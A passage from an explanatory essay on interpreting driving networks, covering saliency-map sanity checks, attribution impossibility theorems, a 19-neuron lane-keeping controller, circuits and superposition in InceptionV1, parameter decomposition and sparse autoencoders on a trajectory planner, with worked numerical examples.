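| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU | Hardly changes (fail) |
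| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | Hardly changes (fail) |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Multiply gradients by pixel values, or by their difference from a reference image | Looks similar, but positive and negative areas are scrambled |

The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying the gradients by the pixel values. A black pixel has value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are, and the object's outline remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after scrambling the weights in several blocks of a network. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no neural network, produces images much like some of these heat maps. A highlighted outline of a pedestrian may therefore show little more than the edges in the photograph.

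They did not test VisualBackProp, but we can deduce the first results of such a test from the algorithm. Scrambling PilotNet's last three layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged, because VisualBackProp computes the map from the activations of the convolutional layers. Scrambling the convolutional layers would change those activations and so could change the map.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attributed Guided Backprop's clean pictures to the negative values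 it discards and to the local connections of convolutional layers. They confirmed that the maps stay almost the same when the user selects a different class. In a driving network, such a method could give nearly the same picture for "brake" as for "accelerate".

Later work partly supports these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed its test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. In ordinary photographs the object fills much of the picture, so a good map and a mere outline can look alike. This weakens the case against Guided Backprop,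 but it doesn't validate any particular map of a street scene, where nobody knows in advance which object decided the output. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on a popular family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. These methods give each input a score, called an attribution, and satisfy two conditions. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

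A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let x be how far a pedestrian has stepped into the lane, from 0 at the kerb to 1 in the middle, and compare two cars:

car A: brake = x

car B: brake = min(3x, 1 − x)

With the pedestrian at x = 0.5, both cars brake at 0.5. If the baseline is a pedestrian at the kerb, where neither car brakes, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both. But if the pedestrian takes another step, car A brakes harder and car B eases off. The gradient is +1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them.

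The theorem extends this to any model family that includes such kinked functions, such as ordinary ReLU networks. If a rule uses the attribution to judge whether braking will rise or fall, and is right at least 80 percent of the time for every model in which braking rises, it cannot guarantee being right more than 20 percent of the time when braking falls. Guessing "rise" at random 80 percent of the time does equally well.

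This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single inputs by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method they tried was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed individual pixels, which matter much less to a driver than whole objects such as pedestrians.

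*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but it has a positive result for scores for groups of inputs. This favours methods that treat a pedestrian as a single unit, as Kim and Canny's masking roughly did.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone left open. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. Similarly, someone who already knew that the braking rule was a straight line could recover car A's rule from the attribution of 0.5. But someone has to establish separately that the model is this simple, which is hard for a large driving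 network.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, car A's attribution becomes −0.5 and car B's stays at +0.5, although neither car has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every such method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with the heat map.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem when engineers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Of the two-weight cars in the previous section, one relied more on the pedestrian and the other more on the brake light, so a faithful ranking must differ between them and cannot be stable. This instability is not a defect for someone investigating one particular car, because the two cars do differ.

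Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so nobody could examine a whole camera image pixel by pixel this way.

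### Training a network to produce clearer maps

Another option is to change the network so that its maps are easier to read. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with TCP, an imitation-trained network that controls the brake and throttle as well as the steering. They added a training term that encourages different activation grids to peak in different places. Apart from a scaling factor, the term converts each grid into shares that add up to 1, takes the largest share at each position across the grids, and sums these. Training favours a higher total. If two grids both have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 over two positions, the total is 1.0. If the second grid has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the total is 1.8.

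They compared the original and modified networks in the CARLA simulator on two sets of routes. The driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on the first set (LAV) and from 58.6 to 70.7 on the second (the CARLA Leaderboard). The infractions were more mixed:

| Infractions per km | LAV, original | LAV, modified | Leaderboard, original | Leaderboard, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
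| Hit a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hit a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Ran a red light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ran a stop sign | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the worse stop-sign result on LAV to speed. The simulator counts a stop only if the car slows to 2 m/s inside a marked zone, and the original network drove so hesitantly that it often met this condition by accident. Its better score is therefore not evidence that it detected more stop signs.

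The maps themselves did change. Depending on the simulated town, the original network's maps covered 0 to 7 percent of the pedestrian area, and the modified network's covered 45 to 87 percent. Part of the gain probably came from highlighting more of the image, since a map that highlighted all of it would cover 100 percent of the pedestrian area. Only about 1 percent of the modified network's highlighted area lay on pedestrians, partly because pedestrians are small, and the overlap with the road surface rose from at most 0.02 to at least 0.30.

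Mirzaie and Rosenhahn have only thin evidence for their conclusion that better interpretability goes together with fewer infractions. Both networks had a pedestrian collision rate of zero, so the much better coverage of pedestrians had no measured effect on collisions. The new term also helped only at some strengths. Four of the six settings they tried on LAV gave a driving score below the original network's 53.1.

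They also correlated the strength of the maps with the steering signals and found weak positive correlations of 0.12 and 0.19, compared with −0.22 and −0.06 for the original network. A positive sign is not clearly better, since steering is positive in one direction and negative in the other. They did not report a correlation with braking. They made the maps with EigenCam, which finds the dominant pattern in the image layers' activations and, like VisualBackProp, does not use the layers that determine the action.

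### What "it looked at the pedestrian" leaves open

Suppose a car brakes, the heat map highlights a pedestrian, and masking confirms that this region affected the output. It is still unclear what the network detected, because the same pixels contain a person, an upright shape, a dark coat and an obstacle near the lane. A network that responds to upright shapes would also brake for a postbox and might not brake for a crouching child. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by replacing the pedestrian with a postbox of the same size, and heat maps for single features inside the network can narrow them down.

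The region may also have reduced braking. If the car brakes at 1.5 with the pedestrian present and at 2.0 with the pedestrian removed, something else caused the braking and the pedestrian reduced it. A map that shows only the strength of an influence would still be bright there. The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether making that pixel brighter would increase braking, so colouring positive and negative gradients differently does not solve this. The sign could be positive for a pale coat and negative for a dark one, even if the car brakes for both people. We can find the direction of the pedestrian's influence by measuring braking with and without the whole pedestrian, as Li, Chan and Chen did with the score for "go".

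## Reading weights by hand, from a 19-neuron driver to a car detector

PilotNet's heat maps did not show what the network detected in the places they marked, or how it turned that into steering. The weights determine what each unit responds to and what its output affects, so someone who could read them could work out both. Researchers have tried to read the weights of a 19-unit network that steers a car, and of a much larger network that recognises objects in photographs.

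### A driver with 19 neurons

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that keeps a car in its lane. Its design, called a neural circuit policy, is loosely based on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Image-processing layers reduce each camera picture to 32 numbers. A control network of 19 neurons (units) turns those numbers into a steering command through 253 connections, or synapses.

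*Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, describes the wiring in detail. The 32 numbers feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron that sets the steering. The command neurons also connect to one another. Within these rules, an algorithm chose the individual synapses at random and made each one excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. Whether a particular interneuron connects to a particular command neuron is therefore random, and only what training did with the connection can be evidence about driving.

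These neurons do more than add up their inputs. Many times a second, each one updates its state with a formula that amounts to a weighted average:

new state = (a × old state + g × resting level + sum of s × target) / (a + g + sum of s)

Here a and g are constants of the neuron, and each synapse has its own target and strength s. The strength is the synapse's weight multiplied by a gate value that rises from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron becomes more active.

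Suppose a and g are both 1, and the old state and resting level are both 0. One open synapse with strength 2 and target 1 moves the neuron to 2/4 = 0.5. If another synapse with strength 4 and target 0 is open too, the neuron only reaches 2/8 = 0.25. The first synapse has the same weight and sender activity in both cases, but its effect is halved. Even in a network this small, the effect of a weight depends on which other synapses are open.

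### What the researchers read from the neurons

Hasani mostly read activations. While the car drove around a test track, the researchers recorded each neuron's state and how quickly it reacted to its inputs, then plotted the values in colour on a map of the route. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, while another made small corrections on the straights.

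The 19-neuron network's overall activity was also simple. A single pattern of neurons rising and falling together accounted for 92 percent of the variation, compared with 51 percent in a 64-neuron LSTM, a common type of network with memory.

In MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani concludes that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The route maps support a weaker claim because they show only when each neuron is active. An interneuron that is active in left turns may cause the steering, or it may follow the turn and have almost no influence on the motor neuron. Tracing its outgoing synapses or switching it off would show which is true.

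A later paper, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), came closer to this. It used decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to describe when neurons in such a network respond. It related one neuron to the car's heading error and distance from the lane centre, and found that the neuron gave finer control when the car was right of centre. The researchers also removed neurons and recorded how the car then drove.

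### On the road

For the road test, Hasani and the other researchers trained the networks on 94 minutes of human driving around a private track in a forest. The car then drove at a constant 4.47 m/s (16 km/h), and the network controlled only the steering. Each network drove five laps with normal images and two more at each of three levels of added random noise. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash.

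The 19-neuron network handled noise best. In two examples at the strongest noise level, it stayed on the road where the LSTM and a PilotNet-style network with about five million parameters left it. The LSTM had predicted recorded driving on the same track more accurately than the small network, with an error of 3.70 against 5.09, so ranking the networks by their error on recordings again gave the wrong order.

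On about five hours of recordings from the Boston area, the 19-neuron network had an average squared error of 3.22, compared with 3.17 for the LSTM and 4.28 for the PilotNet-style network. These errors varied by about 4 in either direction between parts of the data, so the differences between the networks mean little. The researchers had removed crossings, lane changes and congestion from the recordings.

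These results are good for such a small controller, but they come from a few laps of one track. The network never operated the brake, so even a perfect reading of its neurons would contain nothing about pedestrians.

### The part in front of the 19 neurons

The control network has 1,065 trainable parameters. The image-processing layers in front of it have 79,420, almost 99 percent of the total, and nobody read those weights. The 32 numbers these layers output are unlabeled, so tracing the left-turn interneuron back through its synapses can explain its activity only in terms like "input 14 rose and input 20 fell".

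Hasani used VisualBackProp, the method developed for PilotNet, to study the image layers. The maps highlighted the horizon, a sensible place to look when following a road. As with PilotNet, the maps don't show how the rest of the network, here the 19 neurons, used that part of the image.

In the announcement, Alexander Amini, another of the researchers, says that the image layers only extract visual structure and have nothing to do with the steering. This is doubtful, because the researchers trained both parts together. As in PilotNet, joint training can lead the image layers to do part of the steering computation. They might already compute the curve of the road and pass it on as one of the 32 numbers, leaving the 19 neurons to smooth it. Some neurons would then still be active in left turns and others in right turns, and most of the activity would still follow a single pattern. An experimenter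 could check this by testing how well each of the 32 numbers alone predicts the steering.

### A car detector in the weights

The most detailed attempts to read an image network by hand have used InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. The online journal Distill estimated that it has around 10,000 neurons and considered it small enough for a group to work through. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied it as a biologist might study an organism, examining single neurons and the weights between them. They used the term "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them.

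In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each later one, with one weight for every relative position. The grid shows where activity in the earlier unit raises or lowers the later unit's activation. One unit in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights increase its activation when windows appear at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. An online summary of the essay *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* lists the car body as another input.

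A simplified detector with invented weights shows how much such a layout can reveal:

| Earlier unit | Weight at top | Weight in middle | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wheel | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If the unit is a ReLU with a bias of −2, an upright car gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A shop window above a parked bicycle gives 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the unit does not respond. A car lying on its roof gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −3, so the unit misses it. A reader could predict this failure from the nine weights and the bias without seeing a picture of an overturned car, but a heat map of an upright car would not reveal it.

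These weights can be read only because the inputs already have names. If "window" actually detected dark rectangles, the same weights would describe a different rule. Olah and colleagues knew about this problem, and knew that some researchers believed such networks mostly respond to texture. They therefore collected seven kinds of evidence for another family of units, which detect curves. They generated images that activated a unit as strongly as possible, checked which photographs activated it, drew artificial curves at different angles, and rotated photographs to see whether a neighbouring unit took over. They also examined the incoming weights and the units that used the output. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

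The hand-made detector is the most convincing of these checks, because a wrong account would probably have produced a detector that failed. It was still an approximation, since the real curve detectors also had many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. The grids they displayed were often products of two layers of weights, calculated by ignoring the ReLU between them.

### How one unit comes to mean several things

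In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem to detect mainly dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected a better car detector. This is superposition, and they suggest that it saves units. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

An invented layer of three units can store four features in this way:

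| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog facing the camera | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can recover the car and the left-facing dog with two formulas:

car = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3 − 2)

left-facing dog = max(0, unit 1 − unit 2 − unit 3)

A picture of only a car gives 1 for "car" and 0 for "left-facing dog", and a picture of only a left-facing dog gives the reverse. But if the picture contains both, the three units' values add up to 2, 1 and 1. The formulas then give 2 for the car and 0 for the dog, so they miss the dog.

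Cars and pedestrians appear together on almost every street, so training would penalise a driving network for mixing them up like this. Objects that rarely appear together, such as a horse and a tram, could share units with little increase in training loss. The network might then miss a horse standing beside a tram.

Superposition also changes what a weight means. Suppose the brake depends on the three units as follows:

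brake = max(0, 0.5 × unit 1 − 0.25 × unit 2 − 0.25 × unit 3)

The network brakes only for the left-facing dog, even though unit 1 responds to cars and has a positive weight on the brake. A car activates all three units, and their contributions to the brake add up to zero. To see this from the weights, the reader must already know the direction across the three units that represents "car".

Real networks don't come with such a table. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They hoped to find a way to split such units into separate features, which researchers later tried to do by training sparse autoencoders on activations.

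### Why more time would not be enough

Reading by hand becomes impractical even if every weight takes only a second:

| Network | Weights | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Control part of the 19-neuron driver | 1,065 | 18 minutes |
| Its image layers | 79,420 | 22 hours |
| PilotNet | 250,000 | 3 days |
| A large driving model | 10 billion | 317 years |

A list of individual weights would explain very little, even if a team divided up the 317 years of work or a computer printed the list quickly, because weights only have meaning in combination. PilotNet has about 31 billion pairs of weights. At one second per pair, checking them all would take 990 years, and many of the combinations that matter involve far more than two weights.

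The combinations that matter also change with the scene. Let p be 1 if a pedestrian is near the road, let q be 1 if that pedestrian is moving towards it, and let a unit compute

brake = max(0, p + q − 1)

The weight on p is always 1, but the effect of p depends on q. If q is 0, meaning nobody is moving towards the road, adding a pedestrian has no effect, because the sum only rises from −1 to 0. If q is 1, the same change raises the braking from 0 to 1. Each ReLU is either on or off in a given scene, and once we know which are on, the rest of the calculation is addition and multiplication. But 1,000 ReLUs have about 10³⁰¹ on-off patterns. Most of these never occur in practice, and no one knows in advance which ones will. The match strengths in attention also change with every image.

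Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and wrote that they had only begun to understand one vision model. They defend this slow approach by arguing that claims about a small circuit can be tested and proved wrong, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. This is a good standard, and the hand-made curve detector met it. But braking depends on the whole network, and this test applies to only one small piece at a time.

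### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose that a researcher does find a circuit that accounts for the braking. It may not be the only one. Let L be 1 if a pedestrian's legs are visible and H be 1 if the head is visible, and let

brake = min(1, L + H)

In every test scene, the whole pedestrian is visible. A researcher who removes H finds that the car still brakes fully, and reports a circuit that runs from legs to brake. A colleague who removes L first reports a circuit that runs from head to brake. Each circuit reproduces the braking in every test, and neither contains a unit that could be left out. The two circuits give different results when a pedestrian stands behind a parked car and only the head is visible. With the first circuit, the car would not brake, but with the real network it does.

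Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this happens systematically. The networks they trained on logical functions were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and one algorithm could fit in more than one place. More data would not have helped, since the networks had only a handful of possible inputs and the researchers could test them all.

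One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues accept that one may be adequate if it lets people predict and control the network. For an engineer who only wants to strengthen the braking, either the leg circuit or the head circuit may be enough. A crash investigator needs more, because the two circuits respond differently to the half-hidden pedestrian. The ambiguity here comes from the tests, not the network, and adding scenes with only legs or only a head would remove it. But the investigator has to know which scenes to add, and in a large network the competing circuits aren't laid out for comparison.

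Searching for the best circuit is also computationally hard. In a network of 100 units, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose which units belong to the circuit, and a computer that tested a billion choices a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can skip most of these, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable for ordinary layered networks. Given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Many stay intractable even when an approximate answer is good enough.

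These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions are tractable. For a single scene, for example, a computer can remove units one at a time, putting back any that change the braking, until no single unit can be removed. This takes at most about 10,000 tests for 100 units. The remaining circuit is not necessarily the smallest, and it depends on the order in which the units are tried. In the example above, trying the legs first would leave the head in the circuit.

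### Splitting the weights by computer

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to automate the reading by dividing a network's weights into parts that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of it, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced one that needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a complete language model.

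Each part is a small matrix of weights that reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction in the next layer. The parts have to add up to the original weights, but many sets of parts do. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, one for a pedestrian and one for a cyclist, and passes both on unchanged. Its weights are the matrix on the left, and there are two ways to split it:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

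[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Semicolons separate the rows. The first line has one part for pedestrians and one for cyclists. The second has one part for their sum and one for their difference. An input with only a pedestrian uses one part of the first split but both parts of the second. The method favors splits that use as few parts as possible for each input, so it produces the first split if pedestrians and cyclists usually appear separately.

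It also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded parts leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a pedestrian part contributes 1 to the braking, while two other parts contribute 5 and −5. Removing both of the others leaves the braking at 1, so they appear irrelevant, but removing only the −5 part raises it to 6. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested random combinations of removals. The 2026 version searches for the combination that changes the output most, so parts that cancel each other are less likely to pass as unneeded.

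Bushnaq and colleagues used this method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found parts with recognisable functions, including calculations spread over several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. They also rewrote by hand a part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and this changed the model's behaviour predictably. Such an edit would have been useful for the car that brakes on an empty road above 20 m/s, because the engineer wants to change only one rule.

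Larger models have been harder to interpret from their weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone do not contain enough information to choose between ways of splitting them into parts. Their method learns parts and activation features together, and ties each part to one feature. They compared it with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix from each of three language models. They gave a separate language model five text samples, four that had activated the same part and one that had not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

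| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The older method was therefore close to guessing on the two larger models. But the test measures whether a part's examples look alike to a judge, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their parts are easier to label but less closely connected to the weights they are supposed to explain.

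The researchers also ran causal tests. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting selected parts from the weights changed the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. In GPT-2 small, they studied sentences that mention two people and repeat one of the names, which the model should complete with the other name. Deleting one pair of parts largely removed the attention to the repeated name that earlier research had identified as part of this calculation. This is evidence about the mechanism, although some of the parts were less specific than the researchers wanted. One responded to any word after a name, when they were looking for the word after a particular name.

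The largest model that Cao and colleagues split completely was GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices yielded 442,368 parts. A person who spent one second on each part would need five days. The researchers split only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

Splitting the whole network may not be necessary. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation. This would suit a question about braking, since an engineer could choose the scenes in which the car slowed for a pedestrian. However, all the full-scale tests described here were on language models, not driving models.

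### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights in their language models to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task did not need and read what was left.

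In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuit was small enough to explain completely, which has been done for few circuits in any network. Early units detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

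At a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse model is also a separate network from the one already in the car. Gao and colleagues had preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, which would be needed to explain a driving network that a company has already trained.

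None of these models drove a car, but Hasani had trained a similar network on a small scale for comparison in the lane-keeping study. It was an LSTM with 95 percent of its connections set to zero, and its error on recorded driving was only slightly higher than the full version's, at 3.25 compared with 3.17. Like the 19 neurons, it received its input from image layers with tens of thousands of weights that nobody had interpreted. Even if we can read the controller, we cannot use it to explain a stop without knowing what its inputs represent.

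## Braking features found inside trained trajectory planners

To find out what a planner's activations represent, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on them to separate the features that superposition has spread over many units. In 2026, three groups applied this method to networks that plan a car's path.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions, which it selects from a larger set. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together. Gagvani and colleagues used this version:

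z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

Here x is the rescaled list of activations and z is the list of feature strengths. TopK sets all but the k largest strengths to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Training uses no labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

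Suppose a layer has two units and stores a pedestrian feature in the direction (1, 0), a red-light feature in the direction (0, 1) and a car-ahead feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and k is 1.

| Scene | x | Pedestrian | Red light | Car ahead | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (1.5, 0) | **1.5** | 0 | 0.9 | (1.5, 0) |
| Car ahead | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.0** | (1.2, 1.6) |
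| Pedestrian and red light | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.4** | (0.84, 1.12) |

TopK keeps the number in bold. In the second scene, both units are active, and the autoencoder correctly detects one feature. The third scene shows that a close reconstruction can come with the wrong features. The autoencoder detects a car that isn't there, but its squared error is only 0.04, or 2 percent of the squared length of x, which is 2.

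Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem in artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent, and 99.9 percent in an easier test where all features were equally common. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. This is a concern for driving, because recordings rarely show events such as a child stepping off the kerb.

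### What the features of a small planner follow

Gagvani and colleagues analysed the single-camera planner described in the first section, which they had trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's open driving data. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the planner's four transformer blocks, using the 384-number query as it leaves that block. They focused on the last block, which comes just before the planner computes its 50 proposals.

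The autoencoder had 384 features, one per unit, with at most 24 active at a time. Autoencoders for language models typically have 16 or more features per unit. If the planner stores more than 384 features, this autoencoder cannot give each its own direction. Only 340 of the autoencoder's features were active in any of the 106,360 validation scenes.

The researchers linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, and found four groups. One was most active in slow or stationary driving on a straight route, one in fast driving on a straight route, one in left turns and one in right turns. Assigning each scene to the group with the highest average activity correctly identified the route intent (straight, left or right) in 98.3 percent of scenes. Accuracy was 99.8 percent for straight routes, 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns.

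Route intent and speed are both inputs to the planner, so the result confirms only that the autoencoder preserved information the researchers had put into the query. None of the four groups corresponded to pedestrians, crossings or traffic lights.

To measure the camera's influence, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner with each of the three route intents and two ego histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving at a steady 5.96 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

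| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent, history or both | 18.5% |

An effect "in combination" could be a red light changing the features only when the car is moving. About a third of the variation depends on the image, either alone or in combination, while the other two thirds would be the same whatever the camera showed. The features therefore do more than copy the ego state, a shortcut that caused problems for many driving models trained by imitation.

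These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose. Ego history would probably have had a smaller share if they had compared histories at 5 and 6 m/s instead of a stationary car and one at 6 m/s. The shares also measure how much the features vary, not how much they matter for braking, so a feature that rarely changes could still control the brake when it does change.

### Adding a pedestrian to the picture

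The next experiment addressed more directly why a car brakes. For 1,000 validation scenes, an object detector listed the objects in each image, a vision-language model proposed one suitable change, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images. Of these edits, 193 turned a green light red, 145 added a pedestrian, 95 turned a red light green, 46 added a stop sign, and only 14 removed a pedestrian. As in the traffic-light example from the first section, only the image changed between runs.

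Some edits were poor tests. In one, the editor placed the new pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path, where a good planner might ignore them. In another, it added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so a change in the plan could have come from the missing cars. Gagvani and colleagues did not report how often an added pedestrian made the planner slow down.

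They also steered the features by setting a feature to a chosen strength and running the rest of the network. For each feature, they took the 64 scenes in which it was most active, raised it in steps, and measured the new plans. Feature 137 affected braking most reliably. At the highest setting, it raised average braking by 0.715 standard deviations, and braking increased with the setting in every scene. Braking accounted for about 72 percent of the feature's total effect on six measured properties of the plans and scores.

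Feature 137 may represent speed rather than a signal to brake. It belongs to the group that is active in fast driving on a straight route, where we wouldn't expect a signal to stop. In the one-unit network from the first section, raising the speed input also raises the braking, although high speed doesn't mean there is anyone to stop for.

Gagvani and colleagues raised features but did not lower them, so they showed that feature 137 can cause braking but not whether it contributes to the braking the planner produces without intervention. They could test this by setting feature 137 to zero in scenes where the planner slows for a pedestrian and measuring how much it still slows.

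The results of the edits can be checked against those of the steering. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears, and the planner brakes because of that rise, then raising the feature by hand should also increase braking. The researchers compared the two effects for the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians. The direction matched in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a linear relationship with one effect accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

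A feature that becomes active when a pedestrian appears is therefore weak evidence of why the planner brakes. Unedited scenes gave no better evidence, since whether a feature tended to be active during braking predicted the direction of its steering effect for only 56.7 percent of 270 features. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because the planner could use several features together and the scenes in which a feature is most active may differ from the edited ones.

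A small added network that used the features to correct the planner's scores reduced the planner's average error by 3.44 percent, or about 5 centimetres. The same network reduced the error by 2.74 percent when given the raw query instead, so splitting the query into features accounted for about 1 centimetre of the improvement. All of these tests were open loop, with a single five-second plan for each scene.

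### Which score a feature feeds

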